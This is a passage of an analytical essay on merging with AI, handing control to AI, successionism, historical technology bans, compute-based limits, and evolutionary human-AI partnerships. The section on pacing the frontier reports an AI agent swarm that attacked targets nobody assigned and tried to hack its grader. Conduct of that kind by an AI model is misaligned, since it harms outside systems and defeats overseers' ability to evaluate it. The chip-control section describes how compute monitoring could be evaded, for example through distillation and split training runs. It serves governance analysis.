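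Her evidence that linked systems will develop goals of their own is weaker. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to stockpile objects. Nobody taught them that tactic, but the researchers gave them the goal of winning, so the experiment is better evidence of unplanned tactics than of unplanned goals. People have also dealt with harmful interactions between separate systems. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast. A similar halt might work for AI, but someone would need the power to stop systems belonging to many companies in many countries.

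Schneider also thinks that parts lose some freedom when they combine into a larger whole, as cells do in a body. Turchin and Joslyn said that joining must be voluntary. But an employee whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really decline to use it, and people may drift into a global brain through many small steps like this. Human control of the system would protect most people only if the humans in charge were accountable to them, because those in charge could otherwise use it to watch and manipulate everyone else.

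### Who would be admitted, and as what

In the essay on Altman's plans for merging, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that billionaires who live in gated communities and build bunkers won't share a digital afterlife with the masses. Turchin and Joslyn also expected only a small part of humanity to integrate, though they thought most people would not want to.

An optimist can answer that uploading might start with the rich and then get cheaper, as mobile phones and many other technologies did. Lower prices wouldn't settle who owns the computers, though. An uploaded person who falls out with the owner of the servers could lose everything, not just a service as a phone customer would.

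Torres also argues that uploaded beings wouldn't be human. They would have no bodies and would never age, and they could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them would blur. Torres expects them to merge into a single hive mind and regards them as a new species, "digital posthumans". The hive mind seems the most doubtful part, since uploaded people might still prefer to keep their memories private.

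Merging could end humanity as surely as AI succession would, if Torres is right that the merged beings would be a new species. "AI successionism" is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over, even if people go extinct. Häggström, among others, has written about people who welcome this. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a second group, who also want posthumans to replace biological humans but want to become those posthumans themselves. On this account, the two camps disagree only about whether the replacements should descend from us.

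According to Torres, transhumanists who hope to merge see posthumans as transformed versions of today's people. They can therefore reply that a transformation people choose is not an extinction. Biologists make a related distinction between extinction, in which a species' last members die without offspring, and pseudoextinction, in which its descendants change so much that they count as a new species. If every human freely chose to become something else and survived the change, it would be misleading to call that "extinction".

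It is hard to know whether a person could survive such a change, and Schneider is highly critical of claims about uploading. The reply also requires that people who decline can go on living as they are. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it totally implausible, because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

Torres reaches this conclusion too quickly, since posthumans might keep things that weren't useful to them. People today set aside land for wild animals and pay for its upkeep. The comparison isn't very comforting, though, because the reserves are often small and the animals have no say in where the boundaries are.

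### Handing control to a benevolent AI

People could also lose control without merging or dying. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses "handover", in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI and lives on in comfort. When Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco, she found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. Someone building AI at a large company told her it wasn't his preference, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was much better than everyone dying. She also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

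Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines.

The most serious problem seems to be the difficulty of establishing benevolence. Voters can't be sure how a government will behave either, but they can remove it after watching it govern. People couldn't take control back after a complete handover. Suppose a handover has a one in ten chance of going permanently wrong, and ten more years of research would show in advance whether it would. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay would lose less than a tenth of what a failed handover would lose. If research would catch only half of the failures, the limit is a twentieth. This is probably the best argument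 for keeping unmerged humans in charge for now, because they could still merge or hand over control later, but it is a weaker argument for keeping them in charge forever.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alexander's view that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Humans have governed themselves badly enough that a wise AI might well do better. But people could get much of the benefit by asking it for advice. They would need to give up control only for decisions they would refuse or approve too slowly.

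Torres also claims that practically none of the 8.3 billion people on Earth want AI to rule them. This is probably true of most people today, though some might change their minds if the alternative were dying of old age.

### What "superhuman" measures

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She agreed with him that unreliable AI in weapons and vital infrastructure was dangerous and needed better governance. But she thinks calling such machines superhuman devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human.

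Some of what Vallor wrote about AI's limits is out of date, but her point about measurement still holds. For example, we can't learn what the work is for or who should decide by measuring how much a human checker slows down a fast AI. Her point shouldn't reassure us about the danger, though, because a machine could outmanoeuvre people without feeling anything.

Some people go further than devaluing human abilities and welcome humanity's replacement, a view called successionism. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Teslo notes that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

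*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation. People who build a technology they think might destroy humanity feel a tension, and believing that humanity isn't worth much helps ease it. More often, they tell themselves that the risk is low or that it's better if the good guys build AI first. A comforting belief can still be true, but people who hold one have reason to check it more carefully.

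### The Catholic Church and Christian transhumanists

The Catholic Church considers human life a gift from God that each person has the task of shaping. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with the approval of Pope Leo XIV, defines transhumanism much as transhumanists do, but calls its quest for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, which denies that the human form is worth preserving and makes the boundary between humans and machines completely fluid. By these definitions, a planetary merger may be closer to posthumanism, even though many advocates of the merger are transhumanists.

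The Commission thinks everyone desires to go beyond a finite life. It doesn't condemn that desire, but it thinks only God can fulfil it, which is unlikely to persuade non-believers. It also warns, for reasons that don't depend on faith, that dreams of remaking humanity are individualistic, and that markets often harm real people and leave those with few opportunities less free.

Some transhumanists agree with much of this. *On the Magnificence of Humanity* is a Christian transhumanist response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026. It quotes his warning that people may come to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable to improve the species. It also calls AI development "increasingly reckless" and says technology should fulfil humanity, not help people escape it. But it keeps the goal of becoming "more than human". One reader suggested "more fully human"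 instead, because the original wording might imply that God's creation of humans was not enough.

Secular transhumanists share some of these objections. Goertzel opposes control by an elite, and many who hope to merge with AI strongly reject simply being replaced by it.

### What the critics want instead

Some critics want a ban on superintelligence, like the conditional ban the Future of Life Institute proposed. Others want slower development, but not all of them want humans to stay in charge. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, a plan that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project co-wrote, ends with people willingly giving all power to trustworthy AIs. Critics of handing over power see this approach as safer but still object to the outcome.

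In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. But Torres advocates opposing an AI utopia only through debate and persuasion.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which describes its supporters as a "remarkably broad coalition", rejects a "race to replace" people and calls for AI to remain a "trustworthy and controllable" tool that amplifies human potential. Some people who build AI say similar things. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wants the industry to empower people without replacing their agency. Wang also said that superintelligence could advance research faster than humans can understand or monitor, and it is hard to see how people would control such a tool.

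Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two running everything. This would spread power more widely, but Schneider's control problem would also be most severe in this case, since billions of obedient AIs could still interact in ways none of their owners wanted.

Someone who accepts merging in principle could still insist on consent and a way out. Whether a person can leave depends on the kind of merger. A person can stop using a chatbot, and a surgeon can probably remove an implant, but an uploaded person whose body has died has no way back. People also need to be able to afford to leave. If employers hire only people with implants, few can afford to refuse one, even if they are legally free to. Those who refused would need legal protection, such as a right to work and vote without being connected, and enough political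 power to keep it.

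## Whether AI development can be slowed or stopped

A legal right not to merge with AI would be worth little if AI left everyone who exercised that right far behind. So people who want to protect the right, like those who want to ban superintelligence, need to restrain a technology that others are eager to build. Past attempts to restrain other technologies are the best available evidence of whether this is futile.

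Halting a technology means nobody develops it, at least until some condition is met. Slowing it means it arrives later than it otherwise would. Steering it means people develop some versions and not others, or develop it under rules that make it safer. An attempt to halt a technology may fail but still slow it by many years.

### Six technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but did not pursue. Lists like this show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, since they leave out most of the failures. The same is true of the six cases below, although two of them include serious defections.

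| Technology | Who restrained it | How long | Cost to those who abstained | Defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | A pause of about seven months from July 1974, then strict rules that NIH loosened from 1979 | Short delays | Minor breaches |
| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of governments | Since the late 1990s | Very small | Claimed births, none proved |
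| Heritable genome editing | Most governments with rules on it, and scientific bodies | Decades, with tighter rules since 2018 | Small so far | Three children in China |
| Biological weapons | Nearly all governments, by treaty | Since 1975 | Small for countries with other weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and investors in some countries | Decades | More coal burned, and more deaths from air pollution | France, China and others kept building |
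| Mirror bacteria | Scientists, including some who had hoped to make them | Since December 2024 | Very small so far | None known |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), such as putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety measures that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. NIH turned these into rules for the research it funded, and loosened them as experience showed that the work was safer than many had feared. The delay did little harm to research, and bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. Scientists at a San Francisco laboratory who had used an uncertified piece of DNA in the race to produce it later had to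 explain their actions to the US Senate.

The halt on human cloning has lasted much longer. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned cloning babies. A company linked to a religious sect claimed the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method, they got two surviving infants from 79 embryos placed in surrogate mothers. Those odds would deter most parents and doctors even without a law, so the absence of cloned babies is weak evidence that a ban would survive strong demand.

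Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a specific crime. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 didn't carry them out. Existing rules failed to stop the first person to break them, but no race followed, because other clinics lost nothing by holding back. That restraint may weaken, since American startups were raising money for research on embryo editing by 2025.

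Biological weapons are the worst precedent for relying on treaties. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, but other countries still kept to it, mostly because they had little use for germ weapons, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that thought superintelligence would decide the next war would be much less willing to tolerate cheating.

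Nuclear power was valuable and companies wanted to sell it, but nobody began building a new commercial reactor in the United States for more than thirty years after 1978. This was partly because of opposition and stricter regulation, and partly because of high costs and slow growth in demand for electricity. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because power stations burned more coal. Countries can evidently forgo a valuable technology for decades, but they may be wrong to do so, and other countries don't have to follow them.

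The newest case is mirror life. A mirror bacterium would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and they recommended that nobody make one. They thought making one would take at least a decade, so no company or army has had to give up something it already depended on. Companies and armies already depend on AI, though a warning about superintelligence might still come before they depend on that.

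### How AI compares

AI is worth far more money than most of these technologies were when people restrained them. *Slow the AI race?* (AFP, Digital Journal, 2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of the previous year's stock market gains. A government that halted AI would therefore hurt many voters' savings, whereas almost nobody had invested in human cloning.

Countries sometimes refrain from using a technology even when it would be very valuable. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and says large countries have so far resisted the temptation to use it. But a company can't easily charge people for cooler weather, and a country that leaves geoengineering to its neighbours still benefits. AI, by contrast, earns profits for whoever sells it, and a company that holds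 back loses customers.

Restraint should be easier with AI in one respect. AI Impacts uses the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where decision-makers held back because of harms that would not soon fall on them, such as risks to distant people. Extinction from superintelligence would kill the decision-makers too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful if they believe the risk is real.

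Satellites can detect the largest AI data centres, which are enormous buildings with their own power supplies and would be much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden system or answering users' questions. Ordinary use could therefore provide cover for forbidden training, just as civilian institutes did for Soviet weapons research.

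AI also depends on very few equipment suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. None of the biological cases had a bottleneck this narrow. Nuclear power came closer because making reactor fuel takes large, unusual plants, which is one reason international inspectors have been able to monitor it.

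A finished AI system is far easier to copy than any of the physical technologies. Cloning another monkey takes nearly as much skill as cloning the first, but someone who steals a trained model's file has the complete model and can copy it at almost no cost. A ban is therefore much more likely to work if it starts before the dangerous system exists.

Finally, reproductive cloning and heritable editing have a clear legal boundary, because both require a doctor to place an embryo in a womb. The law can prohibit that step and still allow research on embryos in a dish. AI development has no obvious equivalent, because systems become more capable by degrees and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

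### Chips as a point of enforcement

Since nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, many proposals limit the computation used to train it. Computation is an imperfect substitute for a measure of danger, but anyone who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they ran can calculate the amount used.

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Breaking the limit in 100 days would take

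10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips and their cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could look for sites using that much electricity, or ask chip makers where the chips went. As introduced in the US Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

Better methods weaken this kind of control. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, up to 2023, they cut the computation language models needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same ability would take about 1,100 chips after three years and about 120 after five, few enough to fit in one room.

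Publishing methods lets other developers make these savings too. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that rivalled leading American ones on about 2,000 chips, then released the model and a description of its methods. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability without repeating the original work. They may also learn to split a training run across many small sites, none of which looks suspicious.

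But the amount of computation needed falls for abilities that someone has already achieved. A ban on superintelligence concerns systems that nobody has built, and the first of them will probably need more computation than almost anyone can assemble. Discovering methods that need less computation also tends to require many chips for experiments, so limiting chips should slow those discoveries somewhat. Chip controls look like a good way to delay superintelligence by several years, but they would not keep a known technique out of reach for a century.

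### From open letters to deadlines

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute requested a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all pushed ahead, as Mindplex recounts. The signatories included Elon Musk, who owned xAI.

The institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence drew more than 30,000 signatures within days, including those of the prominent AI scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It has not led to a ban either.

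Requests from inside the industry had more effect. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on pacing automated AI research, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, adopted its phrase and aim that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gave was that AI was now speeding up the development of its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

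His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Unlike satellites, evaluators inside the building can see what the chips are doing.

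Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. He agrees that regulation can change a technology's direction, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it made the proposal. A limit on the pace of development generally benefits whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the limit, but it doesn't show that there should be no limit.

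The US government chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord asked for layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

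The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They mildly steer AI development but do not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

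Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called in November for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow development at the frontier. He also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but thinks Anthropic's idea of responsible practice is still woefully inadequate. He adds that when Anthropic stays in front to set a good example, it encourages others to copy its speed as well as its caution.

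The governments that would have to agree on a pause have begun to talk. After a state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this. A hotline can help prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't restrain AI development, and China hasn't agreed to any limit on that. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

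On 6 December Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than he had in November. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if a truly global and verifiable pause included China, "yes, we should do it". He called the chances "very low" but added that "we should try".

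### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while controls on chip exports, action against distillation and better security at AI companies would slow China. He expects China to slow itself a little too, because its rulers see AI as a political threat.

Some simple arithmetic shows why he needs the second part of this plan. Suppose the leader is *L* months of normal progress ahead of its rival. The leader slows to a fraction *f* of normal speed while the rival advances at a fraction *g*, with *g* larger than *f*. The rival catches up after *L*/(*g* − *f*) months. In that time the leader would normally have made *L*/(*g* − *f*) months of progress but has made only *f* times as much, so the slowdown has gained

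*L*(1 − *f*)/(*g* − *f*) months.

If the rival continues at full speed, *g* is 1 and the gain is *L*. A leader that is eight months ahead can gain at most eight months before losing the lead, however gently or sharply it slows down. If the leader goes at half speed and export controls hold the rival to three-quarters speed, the gain doubles to 16 months. If the controls hold the rival to half speed, it never catches up, and the slowdown can last as long as the leader's restraint and the export controls both hold.

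The real numbers are uncertain, and a rival that depends on copying the leader would slow down when the leader did. Still, a country can slow down somewhat without a treaty or giving up its lead, though not for very long unless something else slows its rivals.

### Hanson's objection

Perhaps people could slow AI but would regret it. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *this time is always different* that the world has gone through many huge changes in the last few centuries, most of them unprecedented in some way. Opponents of each change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and they could always describe how the new one might lead to enormous losses. He says regions where they succeeded in blocking a change did quite badly on average. Hanson therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful before he will resist it.

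He finds that most of the proposed reasons, such as that AI will be smarter, faster or more disruptive to jobs, don't set it apart from earlier changes, which were also new in important ways. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit its values from its writings and should be free to differ from their ancestors. He accepts that they might kill their ancestors, but doesn't expect it. To deal with the worst outcomes, he would use modest legal liability and insurance against job losses.

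Nuclear power in Germany fits Hanson's pattern well. But his evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead. A region that refuses a useful machine loses the machine's benefits and also loses trade and talent to its neighbours. A global pause would cause only the first loss, so the regional evidence may lead us to overestimate the harm of a pause.

The same difference also gives Hanson's argument some support. People in a country that bans something can see what happens elsewhere and change their minds. A worldwide ban would remove that comparison, so a mistaken one might last much longer. Hanson has a related worry about committees with the power to block a change until it seems good. He writes that nobody has seen one go on to allow the change, and that such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely.

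That seems too strong. NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA began with strict rules and relaxed them within a few years as evidence accumulated. Drug regulators withhold approval until a company has shown that its product works and is reasonably safe, and they approve new drugs every year. They may seem too slow, but they don't say no forever. Hanson more plausibly says that a global committee would need frighteningly large powers, which neither NIH nor any drug regulator has.

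Hanson's regional record also can't include human extinction, the harm that most worries advocates of a pause, because nobody would be left to record it. The same is true of the failed prophecies of doom that Bailey collected. Since this gap doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, the argument has to depend on evidence about AI itself, such as how systems behave when developers test them. Hanson does ask for concrete reasons of this kind, and the swarm that attacked outside systems is at least one piece of evidence. Someone who takes it seriously can agree with Hanson about most past changes and still want to slow AI development.

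Hanson also thinks people would learn little during a pause, because they learn about AI mainly by using it. Amodei made a similar criticism of the 2023 letter, writing that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A pause in training stronger models would not stop anyone from using and studying the ones that exist. It is uncertain how much that would teach people about superintelligence, and they would probably learn more slowly as the pause went on.

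Liability would not be enough on its own, as Amodei and Mowshowitz both argue. It works well when a company can pay for the damage it does. No company could pay for the death of a billion people, so the threat of a lawsuit is much too weak a deterrent against taking such a risk.

### What people could realistically achieve

Past cases support steering more than the other two aims. Biologists kept using recombinant DNA and made it safer. The bans on cloning babies and on implanting edited embryos also steered their fields while letting much of the related research continue. For AI, steering could mean requiring audits or forbidding certain military uses, and the December deadlines are a small step toward this. Steering requires less sacrifice than a halt because companies can still sell most of what they make.

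Slowing has also worked, sometimes by accident. Nuclear power grew far more slowly than its supporters expected in the 1960s, even with large industries behind it. Chips give governments a better means of slowing AI than biologists ever had, and both the companies and the two main rivals have at least discussed restraint. But nuclear power is also a warning that a slowdown can lead to many deaths, and may continue out of habit or politics after the reason for it has gone. People who propose slowing AI could guard against this by saying in advance what results would end the slowdown.

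Past halts give little reason to expect a permanent worldwide halt of something as profitable and easy to copy as AI. Those that lasted mostly concerned products that few people wanted, and a vast biological weapons programme went undetected for years despite the treaty on such weapons, because nobody could inspect it. A temporary halt on superintelligence alone is more plausible. People could keep using existing AI, much as they kept most of biology when they gave up cloning babies, and there would be few sites to inspect at first. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as superintelligence before anyone built it.

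## Whether evolutionary theory predicts a joint human-AI organism

Slowing AI would matter much less if evolution were going to join people and machines into one organism anyway. People who expect a planetary superorganism often cite earlier steps in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular animals, as a reason to expect another. Several biologists have asked whether humans and AI could take such a step. They mostly describe what would have to happen first, most of which has not happened yet.

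### What two lineages need to become one

Two lineages count as one evolutionary individual if they leave descendants only together (a shared reproductive fate) and if a pair's offspring are also pairs that resemble the parent pair (joint inheritance).

Two species can depend on each other without forming one individual. Maize needs people to spread its seed, because the kernels stay on the cob inside a tight husk, and many farming families have lived mostly on maize. But a farmer's daughter can plant a neighbour's maize or switch to wheat, and the farmer's maize can spread to other farms even if the farmer has no children. Leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm are much closer to forming one individual, because a young queen who leaves to found a colony carries a piece of her home nest's fungus in her mouth. The new colony therefore normally gets both its ants and its fungus from the old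 one.

Biologists call unions of relatives "fraternal" and unions of strangers "egalitarian". Rainey explains that they face different problems. In a fraternal union such as a body, the cells carry the same genes, so any of them could pass on the instructions for building the whole body, but it is difficult to get them to reproduce as a group. The partners in an egalitarian union can already reproduce individually, and their problem is inheritance, because something has to ensure that their offspring end up together.

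The term "egalitarian" fits the start of such unions better than their outcome. The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi arose when a microbe called an archaeon became host to the bacterium that evolved into the mitochondrion. The host's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the cell's genes. Human mitochondria have kept 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Mitochondria still divide, but Rainey (2023), in a separate article on the origin of complex cells, calls them "in essence, subservient".

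In return, mitochondria got shelter and a steady supply of food. Measured by number of descendants, joining was one of the most successful things any bacterium ever did. But a person deciding whether to join a larger organism would probably care more about what life inside it was like.

### Scaffolds and the bacterial experiment

The origin of group reproduction is a puzzle. Reproduction is complicated, so natural selection presumably built it, but selection among groups can't begin until groups reproduce. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can make groups reproduce at first, and he calls such surroundings a scaffold.

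He imagines a pond where bacteria have used up most of the oxygen except at the surface. Cells that stick to a reed can stay near the surface. A single cell colonises each reed, and its descendants form a mat that eventually grows too heavy and sinks. A cell drifting over from another mat then settles on the empty reed and founds a new mat, which resembles the cell's original mat. The spacing of the reeds and the drifting of cells make mats vary, die and leave offspring, even though the bacteria have no ability to reproduce as a group. Cells that spend energy on making glue grow more slowly, but their mats last longer and so can found more mats.

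In an experiment that Rainey reports, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea for partnerships, using two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They added equal numbers of each strain to 60 small wells of broth. A community with an even mix looked yellow.

Every 48 hours the researchers measured the colour of each community, kept the 30 closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the 30 and put each sample in a fresh well, which made 60 communities again. They did this for 35 cycles, or 70 days. The control was the same, except that they picked the 30 communities at random.

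Green cells grew slightly faster than red ones, and in the control they took over every community. A small advantage is enough over that many cycles. If the ratio of green to red rose by 20% each time, a made-up figure, it would go from 1 to

1.2³⁵ ≈ 590,

and a community that began half green would end up 99.8% green. In the other set, the communities stayed yellow. Selection among communities had overcome the advantage of the faster cells.

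A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community contains about 50 green ones, give or take 5. This random variation helped the researchers, because some new communities started with a larger share of red cells than their parent had, and they could keep choosing the communities that ended closest to yellow. But the same variation made inheritance unreliable, because nothing about the red and green cells kept their numbers in balance.

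Rainey expects this to change if selection continues for long enough. If a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that restores the balance, its communities will more often have yellow offspring and will replace the others. In mathematical models of this process, the partnership goes on being inherited even after the outside selection stops. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers sorted the communities until the end. It shows that outside selection can maintain a partnership, but not that the partnership would later last without it. The two strains were also nearly identical, so the experiment is a fairly weak test of whether very different organisms can form such a partnership.

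### AI devices passed from parent to child

Rainey first applies the idea to people alone. A tyrant could treat societies like wells by dividing people into groups, forbidding them to move or marry between groups, and letting groups that met some target split in two and replace those that failed. Rainey doubts this could continue without enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking costly rules. The exception would be a society with one breeding line, like a queen bee's, in which everyone else was sterile. He thinks this infinitely unlikely and "truly horrific". He compares societies replacing one another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, which doesn't make either population an organism.

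Partnerships with AI look much easier to him. Suppose the law requires everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The contents depend on years of interaction with the owner, so pairs of person and device differ. If the device affects its owner's health, choice of partner or wish for children, some pairs will leave more offspring than others. The children's pairs will resemble their parents' pairs. All three of Lewontin's conditions then hold for the pair, although the device can't reproduce by itself.

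Some of this already happens when parents hand down a phone with its apps and accounts. Rainey considers whether the same argument would apply to a hammer, which people also make, depend on and pass on. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. He also suggests that children should probably inherit from only one parent's device. Most animals get their mitochondria from their mother alone, and he argues that mixing two sets would lead to conflicts that harm the offspring.

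Rainey worries most about who controls the copying. A state or a religious group could insert algorithms that steer people towards its own goals, and children would receive them with the rest of what is copied. This danger doesn't depend on the rest of his theory, because a government that edited every child's AI assistant would have great power over the next generation long before natural selection had any effect.

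Natural selection would also be slow. In the bacterial experiment, 35 cycles took 70 days, but 35 human generations take nearly a thousand years. Companies now replace AI models every few months. They also tend to give all their customers the same new model, which removes much of the variation between families. That would leave mostly memories and settings to inherit, and these would have to survive many changes of technology.

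A more basic problem is that AI can spread in ways other than from parent to child. Rainey writes that people and the microbes living in them would evolve as one unit if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and there was "no migration thereafter". He probably needs the same condition for AI devices, but he doesn't impose it. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that preventing the parts from replicating independently suppresses selection among them and lets selection act on the whole.

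Suppose, for example, that over a generation 100 users of an assistant pass it on to 200 children, and it also gains 800 other users. A new version is so entertaining that people have 10% fewer children, but it gains 5% more of the other users. The assistant loses 20 users and gains 40, so the new version spreads even though its users have fewer children. If the assistant could spread only from parents to children, the new version would die out. Rainey's law would therefore also have to forbid people to get AI from anyone but their parents, which would end most of the software business.

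Rainey calls human-AI transitions "imminently realizable" and thinks they might emerge without anyone intending them. A determined government could perhaps impose one, but an accidental transition seems much less plausible while anyone can quickly download a new assistant.

### Three routes to a joint individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, rely less on a special law than on growing dependence. They argue that humans and AI could come to function as one individual "subject to selection at the collective level". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg see. AI already influences whom people meet, their career options and their education. People train AI, AI changes how people behave, and people may find it hard to manage without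 AI. In the eventual partnership, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre of information. The Santa Fe Institute, in *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), says more bluntly that humans could become "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

Michael Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the resulting organisation was more complex and stable. That is true of the whole organism, but people are asking what would happen to them as its parts. Hochberg and Rainey don't claim that the change is inevitable, and think it depends more on how societies govern AI than on the technology.

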